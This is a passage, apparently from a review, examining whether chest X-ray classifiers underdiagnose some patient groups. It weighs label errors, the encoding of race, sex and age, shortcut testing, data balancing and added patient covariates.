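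*Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* found far fewer errors in ChestX-ray14, with the software's labels matching the majority view of three radiologists on 97% of 1,344 images. The comparison covered only whether an image was normal or abnormal, which is easier to judge than which disease it shows. But this doesn't explain why Oakden-Rayner rejected at least 24% of the "no finding" labels. This study's images may have been more clear-cut, or one radiologist may have been stricter than three, so it is hard to say how accurate the ChestX-ray14 labels are overall.

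#### Reports and images can disagree

Better software would remove only some of the errors. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of radiologist labels for 500 CheXpert studies. One radiologist labeled the impressions without seeing the images, and five others labeled the images without seeing the reports. The two sets often disagreed, even though no software was involved. The image readers saw an enlarged heart in 151 studies, but 101 of those were labeled negative from the report.

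Radiologists don't consistently mention an enlarged heart in intensive care, where patients have many X-rays in a row and the heart is rarely the reason for them. If one patient group has more bedside X-rays, more of its enlarged hearts will probably go unrecorded, and a model trained on these labels will learn to give bedside images lower scores. This could partly explain why Bissoto and colleagues' model missed more enlarged hearts in AP images than in PA images.

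The reports also contained findings that the image readers did not record. In 65 studies, the report was positive for pleural effusion but the image label was negative. The radiologist who wrote the report could often compare the image with earlier ones and describe an effusion as smaller than before. The image readers saw only a faint trace and called it negative. Here the report may well be right, so re-reading the images doesn't always give better labels.

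Jain and colleagues then trained a language model to predict the image labels from the report text. Its labels agreed with the image readers' labels better than the radiologist's labels of the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. But the model was trained on the output of a network that classifies chest X-rays. If that network misses more disease in one group, the model's labels could have the same gap.

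### Does the software make more mistakes for some groups?

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested the labelling software separately by patient group, and that the software could be a large source of bias. A year later, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* tested it this way for "no finding", the label at the centre of the underdiagnosis dispute. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups, and judged from the text alone whether the label was right.

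Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* describes a similar check of 1,000 Brazilian reports, in which 70% of the "no finding" labels were correct, so the problem isn't limited to one hospital.

Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two. This is useful but not conclusive evidence against the idea that extraction errors cause the race and sex gaps in underdiagnosis. With about 400 reports per ethnic group, the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. It also checked only reports labelled "no finding", so it can't show whether the software failed to recognise normal reports more often in some groups.

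Accuracy did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) found a similar pattern when it compared four labeling tools with three radiologists on 692 MIMIC reports, balanced by age, sex and race, and 3,665 reports from Indiana. The CheXpert software was right for 90.2% of the MIMIC labels. Each report has 14 labels, so this amounts to more than one error per report on average. For three of the tools, including CheXpert, the error rate was highest in patients over 80, at 15.8% on average. The fourth, GPT-4, had its highest error rate (8.3%) in patients aged 60 to 80.

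These results could arise even if the software handles similar reports equally well for older and younger patients. Suppose it labels every normal report "no finding", but also 15% of abnormal ones. If 45% of younger patients' reports are normal, 85% of their "no finding" labels will be correct. If only 20% of older patients' reports are normal, the figure will be 63%. Older patients' reports also tend to mention more findings, which gives the software more chances to make a mistake.

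Whatever the cause, the wrong labels affect the comparison between age groups. A sick 85-year-old labeled "no finding" counts as healthy, so a model that correctly detects the disease is scored as overdiagnosing. This could explain part of the higher overdiagnosis among older patients, and part of their lower AUROC for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* reports a suggestion from the 2024 study that biases in the labeling tools may explain biases in the models. That is plausible for these two results, but less so for the higher underdiagnosis of younger adults, whose labels were the most accurate.

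Less is known about label accuracy for children. In *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025) write that few independent studies have tested such tools on children's chest X-ray reports.

### Do radiologists miss more disease in some groups?

If the software isn't responsible for the race and sex gaps, the reports themselves might be, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected.

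*From Detection to Mitigation* looked for signs of this in 500 CheXpert test studies that eight radiologists had labeled. For each image, the researchers calculated the share of radiologists who disagreed with the majority, then averaged these shares by group.

| Group | Patients | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 202 | 9.3% |
| Women | 125 | 9.6% |
| Younger (split at age 70) | 196 | 8.8% |
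| Older | 131 | 10.0% |
| White | 276 | 9.6% |
| Asian | 51 | 8.7% |

The study concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps between groups. But the comparison by race includes no Black patients, who are at the centre of the dispute, and only 51 Asian patients. More importantly, all eight radiologists could agree and still be wrong, because they may all miss a disease that is harder to see in one group.

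The eight radiologists also had less information about the patients than those who wrote the original reports. A radiologist in a hospital can usually see the patient's name, age, sex and history, any of which could influence the diagnosis. When Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to guess patients' race from 480 MIMIC-CXR images, the radiologists' guesses were only slightly better than chance. A study in which radiologists read anonymous images therefore can't measure any bias that comes from knowing who the patient is.

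For the same reason, test labels could be fairer if the radiologists assigning them saw no patient information. For *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three specialists in chest imaging labeled 420 ChestX-ray14 images this way, and the majority view became the reference. Such sets are usually too small to compare groups. The researchers chose the images to include at least 50 with each finding according to the original labels. That could leave only about 25 cases of a finding per sex, and sensitivity measured on 25 cases can be off by 15 percentage points or more.

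### Checking the labels against other evidence

The most convincing test would compare the reports with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. A CT scan from the same day can confirm an effusion or a pneumothorax, laboratory tests can support a diagnosis of pneumonia, and follow-up can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer. Researchers could then calculate how much of the confirmed disease the reports missed in each patient group.

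*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* comes closest to this, using hospital records instead of a confirmed diagnosis. The researchers linked MIMIC-CXR images to the patients' hospital stays and chose three outcomes that should be more common in people with a normal X-ray: surviving the stay, leaving within 10 days of admission, and leaving within 7 days of the X-ray. They compared these outcomes between groups for patients the model had given the same "no finding" score. If patients in one group die more often, the model may be underestimating how ill that group is, possibly because its training labels did too.

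The scores were about equally well calibrated against the original labels in every group, but comparing them with hospital outcomes revealed differences between groups. At the same score, patients in the ethnic category "Other" died more often and were less likely to leave the hospital early, and outcomes also varied by age.

It doesn't show that the labels caused those differences. The method assumes that equally healthy lungs lead to the same outcomes in every group. That is clearly doubtful for age, since an 85-year-old with a normal chest X-ray is more likely than a younger patient to die in hospital of something else. Length of stay can also depend on insurance or on whether someone can care for the patient at home.

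CT would be a much better reference. Rudolph and colleagues labeled bedside images using CT scans, but their 166 patients would be too few for a comparison by race. If reports missed 10% of effusions in one group and 20% in another, a study would need roughly 200 CT-confirmed effusions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Selecting suitable patients would be harder than finding enough of them. Doctors often order a CT scan because they saw something on the X-ray, so effusions that nobody noticed on the X-ray are the least likely to be confirmed by CT. If some groups also have less access to CT, the comparison would miss more of their undetected disease. Including only CT scans that doctors ordered for unrelated reasons, such as after an accident, would reduce this problem.

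## Do the models use race, sex or age as a shortcut?

A disease model could score two patients differently because of their race, sex or age, even if the labels are accurate and the images are comparable. The model receives only the image, but it could infer these attributes and use them as shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't evidence of the disease. This explanation involves three separate claims, and papers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

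| Claim | How to test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A network can predict the attribute from the image | Train a network to do so and test it at other hospitals | Disease models may not learn it |
| A disease model encodes the attribute | Freeze the disease model and fit a new last layer that predicts the attribute from its features | The diagnosis may not depend on it |
| The diagnosis depends on the attribute | Change how strongly the model encodes it, or how closely it follows the disease in the training data, and see whether the errors change | The dependence may reflect a real difference in risk |

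A model can encode race perfectly without using it. Suppose a model that detects effusions has two features, one measuring fluid in the chest and one that is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. A new last layer could predict race from these features with an AUROC of 1. If the original last layer gives the race feature a weight of 0, that feature has no effect on the diagnosis. If the weight is −0.5, a Black patient's log-odds of an effusion are 0.5 lower than a White patient's with the same amount of fluid.

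### Recognising race from the image

Radiologists generally assumed that a chest X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than genetic ancestry. The table gives the AUROCs for identifying Black patients that Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study. Emory is a university hospital system in Atlanta.

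| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Emory | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The networks recognised race almost as well in X-rays from other hospitals, so they can't be relying mainly on features specific to one hospital, such as the style of its metal markers. Networks also recognised race in chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

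Racial groups differ in body size, disease and age, and any of these might have explained the result. The team tested several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnostic labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Several recorded differences together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |
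| Disease | Test the image network on "no finding" images | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |
| Image quality | Add noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blur the image | 0.64–0.72 |

The AUROC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, one ninth of the image was nearly as useful as all of it. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that people could not make out the anatomy.

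These tests show that no single factor is a sufficient explanation, but nobody has identified what the networks respond to. Body mass index, for example, is a single number and doesn't capture the distribution of fat, muscle and bone that an image shows. Lotter found that image acquisition is part of the explanation.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced each of 298,827 radiographs to the percentage of pixels at each brightness level, which removed all shapes from the images. They then predicted race from those percentages. Within single hospital systems, their best decision-tree models separated Black from White patients with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.74.

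The paper's headline AUROC is higher, at 0.77, but the paper may have swapped this figure with the model's accuracy. It lists the model, a decision tree, with an accuracy of 68.5%, whereas a neural network on the same task has an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUROC of 0.68.

Brightness therefore carries some information about race, though much less than the whole image. Burns and colleagues also trained a network on whole images from one scanner model, with the tube voltage fixed and the exposure limited to a narrow range. It still reached 0.99, so differences in those settings can't be the main explanation.

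A small study can easily miss the signal. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) reported only 0.66 for race (95% interval 0.54 to 0.79). Gichoya's team suggested that the study's training method was responsible, but a lack of data seems at least as likely, since only 9% of the 1,296 patients were Black, which probably left fewer than 80 for training.

Jabbour's team also found that an attribute can seem visible in X-rays because it is related to another one. Their network predicted from MIMIC-CXR images whether patients were on Medicaid with an AUROC of 0.70, but age alone predicted this equally well.

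### What disease models encode

Banerjee's team froze a DenseNet-121 trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR and fitted a new last layer to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) report similar tests on other networks.

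| Frozen network | What it had learned from | Test data | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Banerjee and colleagues | Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.86 |
| DenseNet-121, Sutariya and Petersen | Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.64 |
| RAD-DINO, Gupta and colleagues | Unlabeled medical images | MIMIC-CXR | 0.88–0.89 |
| RAD-DINO, Askari and Golnari | Unlabeled medical images | CheXpert | 0.78 |
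| DINOv2, Askari and Golnari | General images | CheXpert | 0.76 |
| BiomedCLIP, Askari and Golnari | Biomedical images and text | CheXpert | 0.68 |

The same kind of network, trained for the same purpose on the same hospital's images, scored 0.86 in one study and 0.64 in the other. Sutariya and Petersen used one frontal image per patient, included Hispanic patients as a fourth group, and randomly rotated and flipped the training images. A single encoding score is therefore hard to interpret without the details of how researchers obtained it.

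A model can encode race without learning to diagnose disease. DINOv2, which is not a medical model, encoded race more strongly than BiomedCLIP, and Glocker and colleagues had found that a network trained on everyday photographs encoded it about as well as their disease network. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero encoded much more information about race than radiologists could read from the images. Sex and age are even easier to predict, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00 for sex and 0.78 to 0.90 for age in Askari and Golnari's three encoders.

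### Training on deliberately skewed data

Jabbour's team tested whether networks would use such attributes when doing so helped them fit the training data. They selected training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one version, a network could get every training label right from sex alone. They then tested the network on patients in whom sex and diagnosis were unrelated.

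| Data and diagnosis | AUROC, unskewed training data | AUROC, training data skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Performance also fell when the researchers skewed the data by age, body mass index, race, insurance or marital status. It didn't fall when they skewed the data by whether patients had a pacemaker, but few patients had one.

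The experiment shows that a network can learn to rely almost entirely on sex, but not that ordinary disease models do, because sex and pneumonia don't match perfectly in any ordinary dataset. Effusion prevalence differs between Black and White patients in MIMIC-CXR, but recognising race would help a network predict effusion much less than recognising sex helped it predict pneumonia in the experiment.

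The researchers also found a simple way to limit the drop in performance. They trained the network to detect pneumonia using unskewed data, then froze all but the last layer, which they fitted to the skewed heart failure data. With data skewed by age, this raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, so both figures are uncertain by about 0.1.

### Shortcut testing

To find out whether a model depends on age in more realistic data, researchers can change how strongly it encodes age and see whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14:

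1. They gave the network a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same features.
2. They varied how the age output influenced training. A positive setting made the features more informative about age, and a negative one made them less informative.
3. They trained 125 models, using 25 settings and five random starting points for each.
4. They froze each model and measured how accurately a new last layer could predict age.
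5. They measured how quickly the odds of a positive result changed with age, separately for patients with and without an effusion, and averaged the two rates. This average is the age gap.
6. They checked whether models that encoded age more strongly had larger gaps.

They repeated the test after removing some training patients to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with a larger gap.

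| Training data | Patients with an effusion were older by | Correlation between encoding and gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | about 0 years | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The best evidence that a model can encode age without using it comes from comparing models trained on balanced and biased data. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, the age gap was 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data. Both sets encoded age about equally well, but using it helped only in training on the biased data.

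Shortcut testing can detect that a model depends on an attribute such as age, but it doesn't measure how much harm that dependence does. A small difference in correlation can also decide whether a model counts as using a shortcut. Brown's team also tested a skin disease model on acne and found no significant link, although the model encoded age and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion.

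The test also gives some of the strongest evidence about race. Among 123 models trained to detect cardiomegaly in CheXpert, those that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between Black and White patients (correlation 0.47). Some models had smaller gaps than the ordinary model and ranked patients equally well. But Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average, so suppressing information about race may also have suppressed some information about age.

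### Erasing age, sex and race from the features

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and removes an attribute such as age from its features. If the AUROC then falls, the classifier may have been using age because older patients are sicker. Alternatively, the disease may change the image in the same way ageing does, so removing age also removes evidence of the disease.

Sharma (2026) tested these explanations in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, using cardiomegaly and pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.026 for three encoders. Sharma then paired each sick patient with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age. In these matched patients, the drop was within 0.001 of the drop from erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes. It should have been larger if the disease and ageing looked alike.

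The classifiers had therefore been using age and sex because both predicted disease in the sample, where sick patients were about five years older. Matching only by age left a small loss for cardiomegaly, which disappeared when Sharma also matched by sex. Sharma calls this dependence on age and sex a shortcut, but older people do have more effusions, so using age may be appropriate wherever the same relationship holds.

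Askari and Golnari tested whether erasing information about age, race and sex changes which sick patients a model misses. They erased the information that a weighted sum of the features could reveal, then trained small neural networks to diagnose CheXpert images. The table gives differences in underdiagnosis rate, in percentage points, before and after erasure.

| Comparison | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
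|---|---|---|
| Under 40 against the largest age group | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 against the largest age group | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black against White patients | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The age gaps shrank, which is good evidence that the models had been using age, and AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. This fits the earlier calculation that a well-calibrated model will miss more sick young people simply because most young people are healthy.

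The result for race is much weaker. The change for BiomedCLIP could be due to chance, and the gap for RAD-DINO barely changed. Erasure was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict race from the altered RAD-DINO features with an AUROC of 0.67, and sex with 0.99.

### Does fairness transfer to a new hospital?

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how the encoding of race, sex and age relates to performance gaps. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect "no finding", effusion, pneumothorax or cardiomegaly. The networks differed in their settings and training methods, and some training methods were designed to reduce gaps. The researchers measured the gap in underdiagnosis rates for "no finding" and the gap in the share of cases missed for the other labels.

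Models that encoded an attribute more strongly usually had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and cardiomegaly, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. These correlations across finished models don't prove that encoding caused the gaps, because a training method that reduces encoding can also change other things about a model.

#### Results at the home hospital

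With ordinary training, the rate of missed cardiomegaly differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Two methods could nearly close this gap without much loss of AUROC. DANN trains a second network to predict age from the main network's features, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the worst results and doesn't explicitly remove age information from the features.

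For "no finding", models with more equal underdiagnosis rates between groups had larger differences in calibration. The correlation between the underdiagnosis gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. We would expect this if a model had partly been using real differences in prevalence.

#### Results at other hospitals

The researchers then tested the models on a mixture of five outside datasets. Models with a high AUROC on their original dataset also tended to have a high AUROC on the outside data, but fairness did not reliably carry over. For gaps between age groups in missed effusions, the correlation between the original and outside data was 0.98. For gaps in missed pneumothoraces between groups defined by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest on the original data tended to be less fair on the outside data. The correlation was negative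 in five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three others.

One model trained on CheXpert had practically the same underdiagnosis rate for men and women on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which created a significant gap.

Yang's team compared eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has only home data. They tested the rules in 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, considering only models with a good AUROC at home. Choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps on the outside datasets than choosing the model with the smallest home gap. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gaps.

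This guidance is useful but less certain than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. That p-value, like those in the CheXzero study, probably comes from comparing random resamples. The 42 combinations also share models and patients, so they are not independent. Race was available in only one of the outside datasets, CheXpert, so the evidence on whether fairness by race transfers between hospitals comes from a single pair.

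The selection rule makes sense if a small gap at the home hospital can result from two effects that happen to cancel. For example, a model might lower young patients' scores because they are usually healthy, while some other feature of the home hospital's images raises those scores. At a new hospital, the second effect could disappear and leave the first. A model with little information about age is less prone to this error.

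### Cropping, masking and contrast

Developers might also try to hide race before the image reaches the network. *Drop the shortcuts* found that image augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, makes race harder to detect and improves fairness. Sutariya and Petersen already used augmentation in their basic model, so they tried three further changes separately: blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and increasing local contrast. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on both hospitals.

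| Change | Race AUROC, MIMIC-CXR / CheXpert | Disease AUROC, MIMIC-CXR / CheXpert | Disease AUROC gap by race, MIMIC-CXR / CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 / 0.623 | 0.764 / 0.742 | 0.033 / 0.078 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 / 0.566 | 0.759 / 0.696 | 0.032 / 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 / 0.593 | 0.763 / 0.738 | 0.035 / 0.068 |
| Higher contrast | 0.642 / 0.624 | 0.765 / 0.738 | 0.028 / 0.071 |

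Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to predict on CheXpert with almost no loss in disease detection. But cropping made no difference to race prediction on MIMIC-CXR. The layer that predicted race was trained only on MIMIC-CXR, so race prediction may have dropped on CheXpert because the layer's cues transferred less well, rather than because the features contained less information about race. Masking gave the lowest race AUROC on CheXpert but didn't reduce the racial gap in disease AUROC.

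### Why stronger encoding doesn't always mean larger gaps

Gupta and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between how strongly layers encode race and how much performance differs between patient groups when they built classifiers from different sets of RAD-DINO's 12 layers. Layers 2 to 5 encoded race least, with AUROCs for predicting race of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for layers 9 to 12. But classifiers built from the early layers had some of the largest differences in disease AUROC between patient groups, as did those built from an evenly spaced set of layers that encoded race almost as strongly as the late ones.

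*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports contrary evidence. Along the three main directions in which the foundation model's features varied, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups showed a significant difference. Only 4 of 12 did for the network trained directly on CheXpert, which also had smaller performance gaps. But this compares just two networks, and the foundation model was worse at detecting disease overall, so its features may have suited the task less well.

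These findings can all be true, partly because the studies measure different gaps. Yang's team compared error rates at a shared threshold, whereas Gupta's team compared AUROCs. Gupta's measure would therefore not detect a model that identified a group's members and lowered all their scores equally.

Comparing Gupta's early and late layers also doesn't test what happens when race is hidden, because even the early layers contain enough information about race to shift average scores substantially. Suppose a finding is rarer in one of two equally large groups, and a model makes the best possible use of the information its features contain about group membership. If that information follows a normal curve in each group, the gap between the groups' average scores would be about 6% of the gap in prevalence at a race AUROC of 0.64, about 44% at 0.88 and about 65% at 0.95.

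A model can use an attribute only as far as it encodes it, and the training data determine whether using it improves its predictions. This is why Brown's models could encode age equally well and have very different performance gaps. It also helps explain why Lotfinia and colleagues found that racial gaps in false positive rate hardly depended on what the encoder had learned about race. With every encoder, the final classifier was trained on patients whose race was related to their age and diagnoses, and it could pick up that relationship through age or X-ray view without using race itself.

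## Do balanced data or patient details given to the model close the gaps?

If a classifier makes more mistakes on women, an obvious remedy is to train it on more images of women. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues tested how much the sex ratio of the training images affects performance in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained networks with CheXNet's architecture on sets of ChestX-ray14 images in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. Each disease was equally common in the men's and women's images, and the team repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

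When only 25% of the training images came from one sex, AUROC for that sex, averaged over the 14 findings, was significantly lower than with balanced training. Models trained on both sexes equally did about as well on women as models trained only on women, even though half of the women's images had been replaced with men's. Larrazabal's team saw the same tendency in CheXpert and with two other network designs.

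This is a good argument for balanced data, but it concerns AUROC, and balancing group sizes may do little about gaps that come from a shared threshold. In CheXpert, for example, effusions are less common in Black patients' training images than in White patients'. Repeating Black patients' images until the groups are equally large doesn't change that, so a network that recognises race can still learn to give Black patients lower effusion scores. To prevent this, developers would have to make the finding equally common in every group, as Brown's team did for age, but the model's scores would then not reflect any real difference in risk between groups.

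### When balance leaves a gap between men and women

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the sex-ratio experiment with one image per patient, because some patients in ChestX-ray14 have more than 100 images. For pneumothorax in that dataset, AUROC was higher for men even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, the pattern reversed.

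One proposed explanation for the gap was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed in women's images. Weng's team removed the breasts by cropping off the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. Breast tissue also can't easily explain why the gap changes direction between hospitals.

The most informative test trained pneumothorax models on one dataset and tested them on another. The models had a large gap between men and women only on ChestX-ray14 images, whichever dataset they were trained on, so the cause seems to lie at least partly in the test images or their labels. Olesen and colleagues later suggested a plausible cause, which is that men and women differ in how often they have chest drains. More images of women would fix this problem only if they taught the model to recognise a pneumothorax without a drain.

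### Choosing which patients to add

Balance is not always the best use of a data collection budget, because one group's images may be harder to learn from. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) proposes a method called AEquity for deciding whose images to collect:

1. Developers take a small sample, here 512 images from Black patients and 512 from White patients, and run it through an existing network to get features.
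2. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on increasing numbers of these examples.
3. They fit a curve to the reconstruction error and use its curvature to estimate how many examples each group needs. They do the same for both groups together.
4. If the combined estimate is no higher than the separate ones, they collect equal numbers from both groups. If it is higher, they prioritise the group with the higher estimate.

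The researchers then built training sets of up to 30,000 images this way and compared models trained on them with models trained on the natural mix of patients. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50.

| Finding | Natural mix, White / Black | AEquity, White / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
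| Cardiomegaly | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.61 |

The paper reports that the gaps shrank by 29% to 96.5%, but the changes behind these percentages differ greatly. For atelectasis, the model improved a lot for Black patients and got no worse for White patients, which is the result we would want. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for White patients. For consolidation, it got worse for both groups, yet the paper reports a 29% reduction in bias. The 96.5% reduction is for cardiomegaly, where the original gap was only about 0.01.

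The improvements also mostly disappeared with a better model. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, reached an AUROC of about 0.92 for effusion, compared with 0.64 for the ResNet-50. AEquity narrowed the transformer's largest racial gap, for pneumothorax, from 0.074 to 0.070, and both groups' AUROCs fell slightly. Black patients' AUROC rose noticeably only for pneumonia (0.771 to 0.784). Simple balancing by race changed Black patients' AUROC by less than 0.004 for every finding, which fits Lotfinia's result that balancing an encoder's images by race made little difference.

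### Giving the model the patient's age, sex and X-ray view

Radiologists usually know a patient's age and sex, so it seems reasonable to give them to a classifier too. In *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2019) added age, sex and X-ray view to a ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14. The network reduces each image to 2,048 numbers. The researchers appended three more, with sex and view coded as 0 or 1 and age scaled to between 0 and 1, and the last layer computed weighted sums of all 2,051.

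| How the network learned its image features | Average AUROC, image only | Average AUROC, with age, sex and view |
|---|---|---|
| From everyday photographs, then frozen | 0.730 | 0.748 |
| From everyday photographs, then adjusted on X-rays | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| From X-rays only, at higher resolution | 0.821 | 0.822 |

The three covariates carry some information, since a small network given only these reached an AUROC of 0.61. But adding them to the best image network raised its AUROC by only 0.001, far less than the variation of about 0.01 between random splits of the data.

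Adding these details probably helps little because the image already reveals most of them. Baltruschat's team used the features of the best image network to predict the view with an AUROC of 0.998, sex with an AUROC of 0.94, and age to within about nine years on average. If the image X fully determines a covariate A, then P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X), and adding A can't improve the prediction. The details improved predictions from the frozen features more, perhaps because a network trained on photographs extracts less of this information from an X-ray.

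The way the covariates enter the network also limits how they can change its predictions. The weight on sex adds the same amount to every woman's log-odds. If the other weights stay the same, the model still ranks women in the same order, so the AUROC among women can't improve. The effect is the same as using separate thresholds for men and women. Baltruschat's team did not report results by patient group, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any gap closed.

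#### Better scores can mean a larger gap

Giving the model an accurate covariate can even widen the gap between groups in how often it misses disease. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients under 60 and 30% of those 60 or older have effusions, and a quarter of its patients are in the older group, so overall prevalence is 15%. Suppose also that an image is five times as likely with an effusion as without one and doesn't reveal the patient's age.

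| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the image alone | 47% | 47% |
| Score from the image and age | 36% | 68% |
| True chance at this hospital | 36% | 68% |
| True chance at a hospital where effusions affect 10% of patients at every age | 36% | 36% |

Adding age makes the scores correct at the first hospital, but it also widens the age gap in sensitivity. With a threshold of 40%, the model given the patient's age no longer flags the younger patient, so it will miss more young people who do have an effusion.

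The same example shows when a covariate helps at another hospital. If the new hospital has more older patients but the same risk at each age, the scores that use age remain correct. The image-only score stays at 47%, although the average chance of effusion for such an image rises to 59% if older patients make up 60% of the total. If age and effusion are related differently at the new hospital, as in the last row, the score that uses age is nearly double the older patient's true risk.

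Even then, giving the model a covariate such as age explicitly makes its scores easier to correct. A hospital can do this with Bayes' rule if it knows the effusion rates by age both among its own patients and in the training data. The correction is harder when the network has inferred age from the image, because nobody knows how strongly the inferred age affects each score.

#### Removing patient details and putting them back

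A network that receives a patient's age may still use cues to age in the image. Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024), in *FairREAD*, try to remove such cues first. They train one network to predict age, sex and race, and penalise the disease network when its features overlap with the first network's. A third, small network then turns the patient's recorded age, sex and race into numbers that rescale and shift the disease features. This can change how much an image feature counts for a given patient, so it could in principle improve the ranking of patients within a group. Adding age, sex and race as three extra inputs to the last layer can't do this.

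FairREAD also sets a separate threshold for each group, aiming to make sensitivity equal to specificity within it. Gao's team reports significantly smaller gaps on CheXpert without a loss of diagnostic accuracy. But separate thresholds can narrow gaps in error rates without any change to the network, so this result isn't good evidence that the network itself ranks patients more equally. The team also deliberately widened the differences in prevalence between groups in the training data, to about 16 percentage points for cardiomegaly and effusion, so the benefit may be smaller with ordinary data. A hospital would also need to know each patient's race to use the system.

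### Changing what training minimises

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so large groups count for more. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the images and has an average loss of 0.3, while group B supplies 10% and has an average loss of 0.5. The overall loss is 0.32, and reducing group B's loss by 0.1 lowers the overall loss by only 0.01.

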